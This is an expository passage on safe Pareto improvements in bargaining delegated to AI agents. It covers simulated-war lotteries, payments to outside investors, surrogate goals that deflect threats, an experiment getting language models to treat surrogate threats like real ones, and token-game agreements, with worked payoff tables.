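Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. If both send armies, they fight and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. Neither can safely go without an army, because the other would invade. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts but can't predict.

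A fixed compromise is hard to agree on because each parliament may expect its own commission to get the payoff of 2. But both parliaments could order their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between two unarmed claims as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same numbers as before and should make the same choices. Where they would have gone to war, they now make rival claims without armies, which is worth 1 to each country. The other outcomes stay the same. Each order applies only if the other country has given it too, since a country that disarmed alone would risk invasion.

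Each country is certain to do at least as well as before, even though nobody can say how likely war was. This guarantee assumes that agents play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. That seems natural for expert strategists but less so for language models, because Mikaelson and colleagues found that rewording a gamble can change the models' choices.

Another version is simulated conflict, in which the agents bargain as usual, but the parties honour the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe the simplest form, a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning a real war.

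Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and fighting would cost each side 30. War is therefore worth 30 on average to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker one, so a deal gains them 60 in total. In the toughness model, two risk-neutral agents that reach a deal split this gain equally, which gives the states 60 and 40. But half of their talks fail and end in war, so the states average 45 and 25.

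If a lottery with the same odds replaces the war, the agents still bargain as if failure meant real fighting, so half of the talks still fail. But a failure now gives the states 60 and 40 on average, the same as a deal. The cautious agents in the table have a b of 0.1 and measure their gains relative to what a real war would give them.

| | Talks that fail | Stronger state's average | Weaker state's average |
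|---|---|---|---|
| Real war, both agents risk-neutral | 50% | 45 | 25 |
| Real war, stronger state's agent cautious | 24% | 41 | 45 |
| Real war, both agents cautious | 9% | 57 | 37 |
| Simulated war, both agents risk-neutral | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| Simulated war, stronger state's agent cautious | 24% | 48 | 52 |

A simulated war leaves neither side worse off. Two cautious agents do nearly as well, but if only one state uses a cautious agent, that state ends up worse off.

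This works only if both agents go on bargaining as if the war were real. Suppose the stronger state's agent takes the lottery into account and holds out for 80, while the weaker state's agent still fears a war worth only 10. The weaker state may then settle for 20, less than the 25 it averaged before the agreement. An accurate simulation would also require information about each side's real strength, which neither may want to reveal.

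A failed sale involves no war that could be simulated instead of fought, but *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes an arrangement that might help. In the machine sale, where the gain is 100, the buyer and seller would agree that if their agents fail to settle, the sale still goes ahead at 950, but each gives its gain of 50 to an outside investor. Failure is then exactly as bad for the buyer and seller as before, so their agents have no reason to bargain differently.

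If the investor expects 20 per cent of talks to fail, it will pay up to 20 in advance for this right. If it pays the two principals 10 each, they each average 50 instead of 40. By comparison, an agent with square-root utility that prevented every failure would leave its principal with 33.

The investor must have no influence on the talks, and the agents must not learn what it paid, since the price would reveal how likely the investor thinks failure is. The investor would also want protection against principals who took its money and then secretly settled. To establish that the gain is 100, the principals would have to disclose their limits, which negotiators usually hide.

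### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless substitute that the target of a threat adopts so that threats will be aimed at the substitute. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) was the first published account.

In Baumann's example, Bob can threaten to kill Alice unless she pays him. Alice picks something harmless that would hardly ever occur otherwise, such as a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. She changes her goals so that she cares as much about preventing the sphere as about staying alive, and convinces Bob that the change is real. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere, with the same chance of getting his money. If Alice pays, she loses as much as before. If she refuses and Bob carries out the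 threat, he makes a harmless sphere instead of killing her.

A buyer could protect itself in the same way from a supplier that threatens to stop unrelated deliveries. It would make its agent care as much about preventing the supplier from burning a certain amount of the supplier's own money as about preventing it from stopping the deliveries. That amount would equal what stopping the deliveries would cost the supplier. The buyer might still give in and pay the higher price, but it would not be harmed if the supplier carried out a threat to burn the money instead of stopping the deliveries.

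Baumann argues that the substitute should leave threats exactly as attractive as they were. If it makes them more attractive, Alice loses more to extortion. If it makes them less attractive, Bob has a reason to punish her for adopting it, and would aim the punishment at something she really values. This is hard to get right because the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*.

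Surrogate goals also do not help with ordinary breakdowns. A buyer who leaves for a cheaper supplier is not trying to hurt anyone, so the buyer has no reason to burn money instead.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They drafted 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

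The researchers wanted a model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had given in to the original one, and compared four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning on examples of the desired responses;
- a three-step procedure in which the model detected a surrogate threat, rewrote it as the ordinary threat and then answered the rewritten version;
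- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

Each of the three steps used a separate conversation, because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but only GPT-3.5 was available for fine-tuning. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and measured the squared difference between the two rates of giving in. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure was nearly as good, and the simple prompt did much worse. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step procedure noticeably changed how the models answered ordinary threats.

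The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. It was compared with the other methods in 1,216 further scenarios where a model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The procedure changed the model's choices by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 per cent. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 per cent, or by more than 10 per cent when the model couldn't reason first.

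These models are now very old. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios counted for the three-step procedure. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers needed a long prompt to get a sensible baseline. The models could only give in or refuse, and no real opponent made the threats. The experiment therefore shows that a model can treat a substitute like the real thing, but not that an opponent would threaten the substitute.

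### Would the other side agree?

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues for both simulated conflict and surrogate goals in its 2026 research agenda. Attempts to reduce conflict can backfire if they raise the parties' demands, which makes conflict more likely, or if they lower one party's demands, which makes that party easier to exploit. Under these two methods, each agent demands what it would have demanded anyway, so neither problem arises. The parties also don't have to agree on what a fair deal would be. Breakdown aversion, by contrast, prevents failures by lowering an agent's demands.

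The argument assumes that the prospect of a milder failure doesn't change agents' opening demands. The agenda compares such a change to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A party could agree to take part only if its participation doesn't change the other party's demands, a condition the agenda calls participation independence.

Even that may not be enough. An agent might demand 60 per cent from every counterpart, when it would have demanded only 50 from one it knew in advance would refuse to take part. The higher demand makes a real conflict more likely with any counterpart that does refuse. A counterpart might also stay out of the agreement and bargain harder against those who join.

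The parties may also disagree about which improvement to use. Suppose the stronger state thinks it would win a war 70 per cent of the time, while the weaker one thinks the odds are even. By its own estimate, the stronger state prefers a lottery to war if its chance of winning the lottery is above 40 per cent. The weaker state prefers a lottery to war if that chance is below 80 per cent. They now have to bargain over where to set the chance between 40 and 80 per cent. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party can accept whichever improvement the other proposes, provided that no further change would safely benefit both. Accepting avoids the war but gives the other side the lottery it prefers.

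DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, self-interested agents would accept a safe Pareto improvement without solving this problem first. The agents bargain through programs that can read each other's code. If the programs' demands clash, each program produces a set of fallback outcomes it would accept, and they choose one that appears in both sets. This guarantees each side at least the payoff it would get from the efficient deal that is worst for it.

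In one of their examples, two assistants are scheduling a meeting for principals who prefer different slots. Of the two best slots, each principal values their favourite at 3 and the other at 1. If both assistants insist on their own principal's favourite, there is no meeting. The fallback guarantees each principal at least 1. In the sale of the machine, the guarantee is worthless because the worst efficient deal leaves a party with nothing.

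The result also assumes that each program can check exactly how the other would have acted in different circumstances, and that neither expects the other to punish it for offering a fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers both assumptions questionable. It also says that one of the published algorithms needs changing because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so the counterpart risks little by bargaining harder.

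Reading a language model's weights does not reveal what it would have demanded in other circumstances. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore proposes agreements that a court can check afterwards from the parties' actions. The parties first promise what they will really do after each combination of moves in a token game, whose moves mean nothing by themselves. They then play the token game before acting for real.

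In their example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. A country gets 5 if it wins control, 2 if they share it, 0 if the other wins and −10 if they go to war. The token game turns each payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so winning is still worth 5, but sharing is worth 3.2, losing 2 and war −4. (The paper's table gives −5.5 for war, which doesn't fit this formula.) The countries can produce the −4 by agreeing that a clash will lead to war or shared control with equal chance, so this agreement only halves the risk of war after a clash.

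More flexible agreements help more often. In a 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Letting players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common in token games. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, since they gave the players more ways to divide the benefit.

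### When caution is the better tool

A party can make its agent averse to breakdown without the other side's consent, so this is still an option when the counterpart is a person, a simple script or a company that won't sign anything. It also helps against breakdowns that neither side chooses, such as losing a piece of land to another bidder. An agreement about how to handle failure can't undo such a loss, but an agent that concedes earlier leaves less time for one to happen.

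A principal has little reason to combine a simulated war with a cautious agent, because the breakdowns that caution prevents would have done no harm. With a simulated war in place, the stronger state in the table averages 48 with a cautious agent and 60 with a risk-neutral one.

A better combination might be an agent that bargains normally with counterparts that accept a simulated war and cautiously with those that refuse. But being softer on those that refuse violates participation independence and may give counterparts a reason to refuse. In the example, the weaker state gets 40 if it accepts, but 45 if it refuses and faces an agent with a b of 0.1.

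Milder caution avoids this problem. Against an agent with square-root utility, the weaker state would get only 31 by refusing, so it should accept. In this example, accepting is better for the weaker state as long as the cautious agent's b is above about 0.17. But milder caution gives only modest protection if the weaker state refuses anyway. With square-root utility, 41 per cent of those talks would still end in a real war, compared with 50 per cent for a risk-neutral agent.
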